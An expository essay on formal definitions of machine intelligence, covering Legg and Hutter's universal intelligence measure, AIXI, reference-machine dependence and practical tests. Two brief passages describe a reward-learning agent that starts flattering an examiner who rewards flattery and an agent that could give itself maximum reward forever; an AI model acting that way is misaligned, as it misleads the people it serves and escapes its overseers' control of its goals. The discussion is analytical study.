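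The Turing Test comes from the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Turing suggested that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The game therefore measures resemblance to people, which may require a machine to hide its abilities. The judge's verdict would be the same whether or not the machine had the goal of fooling the judge, though an observer can describe it as having that goal.

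Marvin Minsky, another founder of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence in *The Society of Mind* (1985) as "the ability to solve hard problems". Whether this definition involves a goal depends on what counts as a problem. The *Computers and Automation* paper held that a problem exists only when a problem solver desires an outcome it does not immediately know how to attain. In the 1975 lecture, a test and a generator were enough to define a problem, and neither requires the solver to desire anything. Minsky's definition is compatible with the later account, but someone must still judge which problems are hard. Minsky thought that people use the word "intelligence" for whichever mental processes they do not yet understand.

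The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to modeling intelligence as a system that stores a goal, represents the world and plans. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he argued that researchers had done the difficult part themselves when they decided which objects and operators to give their programs. The criticism applies well to GPS, since people supplied its formulas, rules and differences before it started.

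Brooks built robots out of simple behaviours that ran at the same time. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices and collected drink cans. One behaviour steered the robot until a can was in front of it. The arm's own controller monitored the wheels and moved the arm when they stopped, without a command from a central program. Brooks accepted that such robots have purposes, but he argued that the purposes are implicit in the behaviours and need no stored description.

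Herbert, like the textbook's reflex agents, shows that a machine can reach a goal it does not represent, but not that a machine could reach many different goals this way. A user could give GPS a new goal by typing in a different formula, whereas Herbert's builders would have had to change its behaviours to make it collect newspapers. A definition that requires success at many goals, including ones the designers did not foresee, favours systems that can take a goal as an input, even if they have no goals before they receive it.

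### The four cases

Only Newell's 1990 measure strictly requires a goal that the system itself holds, because it measures how well the system uses its knowledge to pursue that goal. Albus's definition also gives the system a goal, but someone or something else sets it. The textbook rational agent, bounded optimality, the imitation game and Minsky's hard problems require only an observer's standard. The same is true of McCarthy's and Fogel's definitions if their goals may come from outside the system.

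A program that only plays chess solves hard problems, and it can be a rational agent if its performance measure covers only chess. It could approach perfect intelligence in Newell's sense by using all of its knowledge, even if it knows little. But it fails the breadth requirement in general intelligent action, and probably Fogel's too.

The gigantic look-up table would do well in any imitation game of up to an hour. Russell and Norvig considered a similar agent, which looks up the right action for every sequence of perceptions. They estimated that a table just for chess would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They also said the agent would have no autonomy, because its designer would have worked out every action. Bounded optimality rules out the table for any real machine, because none could store it. But Block objected to how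 the table works, not to its size, and the table could count as optimal on an imaginary machine with enough memory.

A system that only answers questions may have all of what McCarthy called the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, since it lacks only the means to act, such as hands and money. Brooks would have doubted that such a system was intelligent, because he thought intelligence had to develop through sensing and acting in the physical world.

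The able person who hands in a blank sheet can still solve hard problems, so Minsky's and McCarthy's definitions count her as intelligent. An examiner who uses marks as the performance measure gives her zero. By Newell's measure, she falls short if she wants good marks, because she is not using what she knows to get them. But if she would rather be outside, she may be making full use of her knowledge by handing in the sheet at once.

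## The Legg–Hutter definition of universal intelligence

Fogel's definition required a system to meet goals in a range of environments, but it did not specify which environments to include or how much weight to give each. Legg and Hutter specified both in a formula for what they called universal intelligence. The formula includes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones.

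### From seventy definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter collected 18 definitions of intelligence from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They built their one-sentence definition from three recurring features: an agent that interacts with an environment, success at some goal, and adaptation to different goals and environments.

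The goal has the least support of the three. Ten of the AI researchers' definitions, including Legg and Hutter's own, mention goals or ends, but only about five of the psychologists' mention a goal, purpose or end, and none of those from dictionaries and groups do. Legg and Hutter inferred the goal from the idea of success or profit, since success requires something to succeed at. The inference works for D. K. Simonton, who wrote of abilities that let a person "adapt and thrive". It is weaker for W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience", where profiting may mean no more than learning. In the 2007 paper, they argued from ten definitions they had chosen for their shared perspective, so the ten agree partly because of how they were chosen.

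Legg and Hutter derived the formula not from this survey but from a ranking of agents that Hutter had already built around AIXI, his theoretical best agent. An earlier abstract, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005), contains a version of the sentence with "general ability" in place of "ability". The psychologists' definitions are better understood as a justification of the formula than as its source.

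Legg and Hutter kept learning in their final definition, but they had to decide how much time to allow for it. H. Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which raises the question of whether a young child, who adapts quickly, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. In their view, someone who immediately solves a hard problem is showing experience, while someone who solves it eventually may only have tried a vast number of solutions. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows.

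Legg and Hutter left several things out of their definition. A. Anastasi had tied intelligence to survival and advancement within a particular culture, but they treated culture as part of the environment. V. A. C. Henmon had counted knowledge as intelligence, and they asked whether a library is intelligent. J. Drever required an individual to be aware, "however dimly", of how its behaviour bears on an objective. They noted that his definition was very similar to theirs, which does not require awareness. They also dropped the comparison with other people on which IQ scores depend, because the performance of machines keeps changing. Finally, they rejected limits on computing resources as part of the definition.

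Sternberg meant the goals people choose for themselves, such as good grades or a career in basketball. In Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition the goals could be anyone's, and in their formula they come from the environment.

### The coin game as two functions

A history is the record of everything that has passed between an agent and its environment, starting with the environment's first signals. Legg and Hutter write it as o<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub>o<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub>…, where *o* is an observation, *r* a reward between 0 and 1, and *a* an action.

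The agent, written π, is a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. In the Two Coins Game, a player who always guesses one head gives that guess a probability of 1 after every history. A player who guesses at random gives each of the three guesses a probability of one third.

The environment, written μ, is a function of the same kind. It takes the history, including the latest action, and assigns a probability to each possible combination of observation and reward. Suppose the coins are fair and the player has just guessed two heads. Then μ assigns a probability of one quarter to two heads with a reward of 1, one half to one head with no reward, and one quarter to no heads with no reward.

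### Adding up the reward

A successful agent collects a lot of reward, but the agent that collects the most over a short period may not collect the most over a long one. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. Another agent explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up after 640 cycles.

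Reinforcement learning researchers usually handle this by discounting, which means counting a reward for less the later it comes. If each cycle of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 when it is ten cycles away and for about 0.004 when it is a hundred away. An agent then has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter objected that any fixed horizon is too short for some task, and they did not want a definition that changed with an adjustable number. Instead, they admitted only environments in which the rewards can never add up to more than 1. The agent's value in an environment is then the total reward it can expect:

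V(π, μ) = E(r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + r<sub>3</sub> + …) ≤ 1

Here E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways the interaction might go.

As Legg and Hutter describe it, the Two Coins Game breaks this rule, because it can pay a dollar in every round forever. One fix is to pay 50 cents for a correct guess in the first round and halve the payment in each later round, so that nobody can win more than a dollar in total. With fair coins, the player who always guesses one head then has a value of 0.5, and the random guesser has a value of one third.

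When the coins land heads four times in five, a player who guesses one head for the first ten rounds and two heads afterwards earns barely more than the 0.32 from always guessing one, because the first ten rounds account for all but a thousandth of the money. If the game instead pays a tenth of a cent for each correct guess in the first thousand rounds and nothing afterwards, the same player earns about 0.637, close to the 0.64 from always guessing two. How fast an agent has to learn therefore depends on the environment, and the formula includes environments of both kinds.

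Legg and Hutter defended their limit on rewards against the concern that it may be unrealistic to expect one in the universe. They argued that rewards do not come from the universe itself. In their view, a reward is an interpretation of what happens, as pain is when a person touches something hot. They still kept this interpretation out of the agent's control, because a perfect agent could otherwise give itself the maximum reward forever. They suggested that taking drugs might be the human equivalent.

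### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter wanted as wide a range of environments as possible, but most conceivable environments have no finite description, and a computer could not run them as tests. They therefore included every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. These environments can still involve chance, since the probabilities of a series of coin tosses are easy to calculate even though nobody can calculate the results. Legg and Hutter added that no law of standard physics, including quantum theory, is known to fall outside this range.

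The range of environments is infinite, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but it gives 58 for the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule.

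Following Occam's razor can sometimes lead to a worse result than ignoring it. Suppose a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the 13th note, any intelligent player will have learned to say yes. But the man shoots players who say yes to the 13th note, so a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive by saying no. Legg and Hutter wanted the intelligent player to do better on average. Their weights achieve this because a game with an exception at the 13th note takes longer to describe than the same game without one, so it gets less weight.

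The weights depend on how complex an environment is, regardless of how hard it is. Legg and Hutter imagine a world full of intricate patterns in which the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does. They still weight this world by its complexity, because Occam's razor concerns which world the agent is likely to be in. As a result, every agent's score includes the reward from such environments, even if the agent only repeats the same output forever.

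Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a long random string almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will print it. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. The environment gets the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, which halves with each additional bit because a bit has two possible values. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, and Hibbard (2008) showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted.

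### The formula and a toy calculation

The universal intelligence of an agent is its value in every environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments with bounded total reward. No program for the reference machine is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. Υ (capital upsilon) therefore lies between 0 and 1.

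Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. A generalist has a value of 0.5 in each. A specialist has a value of 1 in the most complex one and 0 in the others.

| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's contribution | Specialist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 0.0313 | 0.0156 | 0 |
| 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0.0020 | 0.0039 |
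| Total | 0.1602 | 0.0801 | 0.0039 |

The generalist scores about twenty times as much as the specialist. But if the specialist were perfect in the simplest environment and failed at everything else, it would score 0.125 and beat the generalist. Breadth raises the score only because each further environment adds something to the total, and success in one very simple environment can add more than moderate success in many complex ones. The phrase "a wide range of environments" therefore describes the formula only loosely.

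The formula can also be read as the agent's value in one composite environment, which is how Legg and Hutter (2006) wrote it in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter version of their argument. In the toy example, the composite environment puts the agent in the simplest environment with a probability of 1/8, in the next with 1/32 and in the most complex with 1/256, and otherwise gives it no reward. The generalist can again expect about 0.08. On this reading, universal intelligence is skill in a single environment whose rules the agent does not know in advance, though simple rules are more likely than complex ones. The agent has to work out from its observations and rewards which of the original environments it is in.

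### A ladder of agents

Legg and Hutter compared several imaginary agents and one real machine to see whether the formula ranks agents sensibly. They could not calculate any of the scores, so they argued for the rankings informally.

An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom of the universal intelligence scale. It collects reward in environments where every agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. Legg and Hutter expected only agents that tried to do badly to score lower.

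Deep Blue has a very high value in the chess environment and a low value elsewhere. If the shortest program for chess and an opponent were, for illustration, 1,000 bits long, perfect play could add at most 2<sup>−1000</sup> to Deep Blue's score. The formula would therefore barely distinguish Deep Blue from a program that lost every game and could do nothing else, because the score reflects generality far more than skill at chess.

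The next agent is a simple learner that keeps statistics on the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action that has brought the most reward so far 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Legg and Hutter placed it above Deep Blue because it can learn basic regularities in many environments.

The simple learner looks only at its latest observation, which is a handicap in a game that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate between "up" and "down". A learner that also considers the last two cycles can discover this, while the simple learner mostly repeats whichever action has brought the most reward. The simple learner probably does worse here than an agent acting at random, whose action differs from its previous one half the time. The ranking can hold only for the weighted total across environments,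 not for each environment.

Legg and Hutter argued that the learner that uses more history should outrank the simple one because it can adapt to every regularity that the simple one can. But it may take longer to adapt because it needs separate statistics for each possible version of the last two cycles. There are 16 versions if there are two actions, two possible rewards and no other observations. The learner may therefore get less reward than the simple one in an environment that gives most of its reward early, so their argument makes the ranking plausible but does not prove it.

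An agent can also look further ahead. In another game, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting for two cycles. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom except when it climbs by chance, while one that adds up its estimates for the next two rewards will climb.

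Legg and Hutter were unsure how a human would score on their measure. People would do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and some learning algorithms might score higher. That result would be odd for a measure of success in the world people live in, but less so for Legg and Hutter's, which gives that world no special place.

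### Answering and acting

In the formula, answering a question is a kind of action. Actions are only symbols, and the environment determines their effects. The word "climb" might move a body up a slide in one environment and fill a blank on an exam in another. A system that only answers questions is therefore an agent, and it does well in an environment where an examiner rewards correct answers. If the examiner rewards flattery instead, a system that keeps giving true answers will do badly, whereas an agent that learns from reward will start to flatter.

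Legg and Hutter discussed the C-Test, developed by José Hernández-Orallo, which would suit a question-answering system. It asks for the next item in sequences such as a, d, g, j, and measures the complexity of each problem with a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test. They criticized the test mainly for being passive, because an answer has no effect on what comes next. They wrote of a similar proposal that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

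The slide game supports this criticism. An agent that hasn't been told about the slide can learn how much reward sliding brings only by climbing at least once. A system could therefore be excellent at predicting sequences and still score poorly because it never experiments. A programmer could compensate by asking the system in every cycle which action would bring the most reward in the long run, taking into account what each action might reveal, and then carrying out the answer. The combination might score very highly, but the score would measure the system together with the programmer's procedure.

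### The look-up table

Legg and Hutter accepted that Block's gigantic look-up table challenges their measure as it does the Turing Test. Because total reward is limited, the challenge can be stated exactly. In the coin game with halving payments, there are 29,524 sequences of results that a player might have seen before one of the first ten guesses. A table with one entry for each sequence can reproduce the first ten guesses of any player who follows a definite rule, however clever, and its winnings will fall short of that player's by at most a thousandth of a dollar.

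The same reasoning applies to the sum over all environments. Because the total reward in each environment is bounded, an agent receives nearly all of its expected reward within some finite time. The framework allows only finitely many actions and perceptions, so a finite table can specify the agent's actions during that time. For any agent, there is therefore a table whose universal intelligence is at least as high, or lower by an arbitrarily small amount.

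Legg and Hutter replied that a machine with a high score can, by definition, operate successfully in a wide range of environments, and that nothing else matters. This is a reasonable position for an engineer who wants a machine that works. But as a reply to Block, it assumes that performance alone determines whether a machine is intelligent, which he denied.

Block uses "intelligence" in a partly different sense from Legg and Hutter. He was asking whether a machine thinks or reasons, and he expressly set aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale, which they could keep as a measure of general performance even if they conceded that a high score does not show thought. But they also held that a formal definition must above all describe something that people can reasonably call intelligence, so if people agree with Block that the table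 is not intelligent, that is evidence against the definition.

Requiring success in many environments does deal with another of Block's examples. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White in one game and Black in the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other grandmaster. This guarantees him half the points without understanding chess. In most environments Jones would have no grandmasters to copy, so the trick would not earn him a high score. The table does not have this weakness, because its makers can add entries for as many environments as they like.

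Legg and Hutter cannot exclude the table for being too large either, because they rejected limited resources as part of the definition. Block also argued that requiring limited resources would concede his point, because the requirement concerns how a machine produces its behaviour.

Block had said that all the intelligence the table exhibits belongs to its programmers. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replied that nobody needs to think up the entries. If researchers one day have a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table that gives the same replies for an hour. McDermott regarded this conversion as a way of optimising the program, so he argued that anyone who would call the original intelligent should be willing to call the table intelligent too. He thought people deny that the table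 is intelligent because they look at the trivial program that searches it and not at the table as a whole.

This shows that Block's example does not depend on human programmers. It is less clear that intelligence survives the conversion. A printed table of logarithms gives the same results as the calculations that produced it, but no calculation takes place in the book. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a process will say that the conversion removed it, while someone who thinks of it as reliable results will disagree. McDermott argued only that nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand, which does not show that the table is intelligent.

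### The Chinese room and consciousness

In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. To people outside, the replies seem to come from someone who understands the language. Searle concluded that a system can appear intelligent without understanding anything.

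Legg and Hutter answered that their formula already accounts for any understanding that affects measurable performance, because it covers performance in all well-defined environments. They saw no practical importance in understanding that does not affect performance, and they were not sure how anyone could define it.

This reply works better than the one to Block, because Legg and Hutter never claimed to measure understanding separately. But they interpreted "measurable" too narrowly, since a difference can be measurable without being a difference in performance. Someone who opened the door of the room could observe that the man, unlike a Chinese speaker, was following rules and could not read the messages, even if his answers were perfect.

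Legg and Hutter treated consciousness, emotion and free will in the same way. They did not deny that these exist, but said they matter to the measure only as far as they affect performance. They expected creativity, suitably defined, to have a large effect. For consciousness, their reply is sound if the question is how well a machine performs, but it does not address Drever's view that even the lowest form of intelligence requires some dim awareness of an objective.

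Performance alone is enough to judge a machine only if someone knows how well it performs in every environment. Testers can try only a sample of environments, and a lookup table made for that sample could score as well as a general agent and then fail in the next environment. Legg and Hutter raised this problem against a proposal to define intelligence as excellence at all established tests of human intelligence. They wrote that a computer might earn a respectable IQ through separate algorithms for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, and be next to useless at anything else. A tester who looked inside would find the separate algorithms at once. Even someone who cares only about performance therefore has a reason to ask how a machine works, because knowing this helps to predict its performance in untried environments.

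## AIXI and whether the measure can rank agents objectively

Legg and Hutter derived their measure from a ranking of agents with AIXI, a hypothetical agent, at the top, and no agent can score higher on the measure than AIXI. Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 as the agent that maximises expected reward when it does not know which environment it is in. The measure scores every other agent by the same standard, so its ideal of intelligence was a reward maximiser from the start.

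### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI treats every program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. It then picks the action that leads to the most reward on average across these hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give formulas that combine into this rule for the action at step *t*:

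a<sub>t</sub> = arg max<sub>a(t)</sub> Σ<sub>e(t)</sub> … max<sub>a(m)</sub> Σ<sub>e(m)</sub> (r<sub>t</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) ξ(e<sub>1:m</sub> ‖ a<sub>1:m</sub>)

ξ(e<sub>1:m</sub> ‖ a<sub>1:m</sub>) = Σ<sub>p</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>

Here *a* is an action, *e* is a percept (an observation together with its reward *r*), and *m* is the last step that AIXI plans for. The second line mixes the hypotheses by adding up the weights of all programs *p* that print the percepts e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>m</sub> when given the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub>, where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. AIXI learns because programs that would have printed anything other than what it has seen drop out of the sum. The first line describes the planning and is easiest to follow from the last step backwards. AIXI takes the best of its actions but averages over percepts, which it does not control.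 "Arg max" means the action that gives the largest result.

Suppose AIXI can press button A or button B, and only two programs fit its observations so far. In both, A always gives a reward of 0.5. In the first program, which is two bits long, B always gives 0. In the second, which is three bits long, B always gives 1. The programs have weights of 1/4 and 1/8, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. With one press left, AIXI chooses A, because B's expected reward is only 1/3. With three presses left, pressing A every time gives a total of 1.5. If AIXI presses B first, there is a 1/3 chance that it gets 1 and keeps pressing B, for a total of 3. Otherwise, it gets 0 and switches to A, for a total of 1. The expected total is about 1.67, so AIXI tries B first. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because this calculation already includes the value of what it learns from the first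 press.

No computer can carry out this calculation in general. The sum includes infinitely many programs, and when a program has not yet printed its next percept, there is no general way to tell whether it ever will. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that was certain to settle eventually on the right one. A program could produce such guesses for an agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best.

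A finite look-up table can nearly match the score of any agent, including AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) used such tables in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to prove that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, although no general procedure could fill in the entries.

The agent with the lowest score is one Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister. It has the same hypotheses as AIXI and plans equally far ahead, but chooses the actions with the lowest expected reward. They point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. The two agents differ only in what they aim for, so the gap between their scores cannot come from a difference in knowledge or foresight.

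The rest of AIXI's design also does not require reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to other utility functions, which assign a value to a whole history instead of adding up rewards. Such an agent could predict as well as AIXI and plan as carefully, yet score lower on the 2007 measure because it valued something other than reward.

### Changing the reference machine

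An environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, which depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter considered Kolmogorov complexity nearly independent of this choice. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program, whatever the object. An extra hundred bits make little difference when a string's shortest program is a million bits long.

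The weights are much more sensitive because each additional bit halves them, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. The environments with the most influence on the score also have the shortest programs, so a few bits are a large proportion of their length.

In the earlier toy example, three environments had complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. A generalist that earned half the available reward everywhere outscored a specialist that was perfect only in the most complex one, by about twenty to one. Suppose that another reference machine gives the same environments complexities of 8, 6 and 2 bits:

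| Old complexity | New complexity | New weight | Generalist's contribution | Specialist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0.0020 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 6 bits | 0.0156 | 0.0078 | 0 |
| 8 bits | 2 bits | 0.2500 | 0.1250 | 0.2500 |
| Total | | 0.2695 | 0.1348 | 0.2500 |

The specialist now scores nearly twice as high as the generalist, although neither agent's behavior has changed. No environment's complexity has changed by more than six bits, so the ranking can reverse even when the translation program is very short. If the specialist's environment were chess, the new machine would be like a programming language with chess built in, and a program that only plays chess would outrank the generalist.

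*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which presents universal intelligence as a formal definition with AIXI as its upper bound, describes the preference for simpler environments as mathematically motivated and not arbitrary. There are good arguments for giving simpler environments more weight, but they do not determine which machine to use for counting the bits. In the example, the weight halves with each additional bit on both machines.

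### A prior that stops AIXI exploring

In pure prediction, experience corrects for a badly chosen reference machine. Someone who guesses the next digit of a sequence sees the right digit afterwards, whatever the guess was. If a program generates the sequence, changing the reference machine changes the bound on total mistakes only by a constant. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter showed that the effects of a bad prior (the weights that AIXI starts with) can last forever.

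Adding a third program to the two-button example shows how. In this program, A gives a reward of 0.5 until the agent presses B, after which the agent never receives any reward again. The reference machine could make this program so short that it has a probability of 0.9, with the other two sharing the remaining 0.1 as before. With three presses left, trying B is then worth about 0.17, while pressing A is still worth 1.5. AIXI presses A and receives 0.5, as all three programs predicted, so their probabilities stay the same. It will keep pressing A even if B would have given twice the reward, and giving it more time does not help.

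Leike and Hutter proved that such a trap can be built around any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that a program can follow. They construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture of hypotheses as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a large weight. Under the resulting "dogmatic prior", AIXI follows the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so falls below a threshold, which they can set as close to zero as they like. For example, in a task that rewards each correctly predicted binary digit, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third digit right, even though random guessing would get half of them right.

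The original proof uses a set of possible environments that contains the mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets that do not contain it. The adapted proof pairs each environment with a twin that is identical while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward once the agent deviates. The adaptation matters for the measure because Legg and Hutter used a smaller set of environments than Leike and Hutter did.

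The same construction makes the ranking of agents depend on the reference machine. AIXI has the highest score only if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different machine. They also proved that for any computable policy, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. One of their examples is a policy of doing nothing, which would score near the maximum on such a machine whether or not the agent following it could do more.

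These machines seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. But in Leike and Hutter's construction, a threshold of one thousandth needs only about ten extra bits in one direction. The other direction takes more because the translation has to describe the policy, though a policy such as doing nothing has a short description. The proposal also requires people to agree on the standard machine first. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this by looking for a stable distribution over all universal machines, based on how easily they imitate one another, and found that none exists.

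Leike and Hutter concluded that scores on the measure are entirely subjective. They are right if they mean that the formula alone does not fix a ranking. The conclusion would be too strong if applied to every practical comparison, because two agents may rank in the same order on every machine anyone has reason to use. The proofs do not show how often this happens.

### The No Free Lunch objection

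Another objection is to the idea of success in general. The No Free Lunch theorems in machine learning and optimisation show that no method does better on average than any other if all possible problems count equally. Bruce Edmonds argued from this that a universal definition of intelligence is impossible. In 2009, Bill Hibbard proved a No Free Lunch result for a version of Legg and Hutter's measure whose environments are finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states.

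A small example shows why such results hold. There are eight possible sequences of three coin tosses. Suppose one player always predicts that the third toss will match the second, and another always predicts that it will differ. Each is right for exactly four of the eight sequences, and the same is true of any other rule for predicting the third toss from the first two.

Legg and Hutter, however, gave simpler environments more weight. If the two simplest sequences, three heads and three tails, count double, the player who predicts a match gets 6 points out of 10 and the other gets 4. The theorem requires all environments to count equally, so it does not apply to their measure, and Edmonds's objection does not show that such a measure is impossible.

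But this reply makes the measure depend entirely on its weights. If the two alternating sequences count double instead, the player who predicts a difference gets 6 points and the other gets 4. A reference machine with a short instruction for alternating would have this effect. More generally, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, because wherever two agents choose differently, some computable environment rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. This kind of comparison therefore can't rank agents without weights.

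A universal score therefore depends on a judgement about which environments an agent is likely to face or which ones matter. Occam's razor is a reasonable general guide to which environments are likely, but it does not settle close cases or show that people have the simplest environments in mind when they call someone intelligent.

### Attempts at a usable test

Even with a chosen reference machine, the score is not computable, so a practical test has to estimate it by sampling environments. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed an "anytime intelligence test" intended for people, animals and machines of any ability and speed. A tester could stop it at any moment and get an approximate score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran.

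The test adapts to the examinee's level, which avoids wasting time on environments that are far too easy or too hard. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe required each environment to distinguish between agents and to respond immediately to the agents' actions. They also required environments to be balanced, so that an agent acting at random should score zero. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that a computer can calculate. They also gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had, which reduces the influence of a few trivial ones.

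In 2011, a group led by Javier Insa-Cabrera that included Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried a much simplified interactive test on people. According to Legg and Veness's *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the test environments had only three, six or nine states, randomly connected. Rewards and punishments moved around these states along a fixed random path. The group estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a common file-compression program. People did no better than tabular Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state.

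The more plausible explanation for this result is that the test left out most of what makes people intelligent, though it might also mean that people are less generally intelligent than they suppose. Legg and Veness suspected that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. People spend years learning about objects, language and each other, and can use almost none of that knowledge in a world of nine states. A test that included more of the everyday world would probably favour people, but that would be because its designers had decided to give the everyday world more weight.

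Legg and Veness built their own test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), to stay closer to the 2007 formula. Their reference machine runs a version of BF, a programming language with eight instructions, plus an instruction they added for random numbers. They generate environments by writing programs at random. Each additional bit makes a program half as likely to be generated, so shorter programs get more weight without anyone having to calculate their complexity. This saves a great deal of computation, because finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-Test had required running more than two trillion programs.

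Each program takes the agent's action as input and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Legg and Veness allowed 1,000 steps of computation per cycle and discarded programs that took longer, since there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish. About 90 per cent of programs stayed within the limit. Legg and Veness ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. The AIQ is the agent's average reward over all the sampled programs.

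They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 samples. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents came out in the expected order:

1. an agent that acted at random;
2. one that kept an average reward for each action and ignored its observations;
3. three versions of Q-learning, with the more sophisticated ones scoring higher;
4. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI.

MC-AIXI learned more slowly than some of the other agents and lost its lead in shorter runs. So even with a fixed reference machine, the ranking depends on how much time agents have to learn. Legg and Veness also found that MC-AIXI's score rose consistently as they let it search further before each action, which strengthens the result for long runs.

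This experiment shows that a version of the measure can rank simple learning programs sensibly, but it is much weaker evidence that the choice of machine does not matter. Legg and Veness found that the results stayed broadly the same when they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape and the order in which programs printed their output. But these are small changes to one machine, and they acknowledged that they had tried no other. They expected a machine based on Lisp, a language built around lists, to favour agents that are good with lists, and one based on the logic language Prolog to favour agents that are good with rules. Repeating the test on languages this different would show how much the ranking of ordinary agents varies, which neither this experiment nor Leike and Hutter's proofs can establish.

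### An agent inside its world

Besides depending on the reference machine, AIXI and the measure assume that the agent stands outside its environment. The agent and environment exchange actions and percepts, but nothing in the environment can change how the agent chooses. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. AIXI can allow for the game ending, but not for the game rewriting the player. The assumption does not hold for real machines, because their hardware can overheat and people can alter their programs.

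The assumption that AIXI's environment is among its hypotheses fails when that environment contains a second AIXI. The hypotheses are programs, and no program can do exactly what AIXI does. Meulemans and colleagues explain that neither agent is then guaranteed to become accurate at predicting the other.

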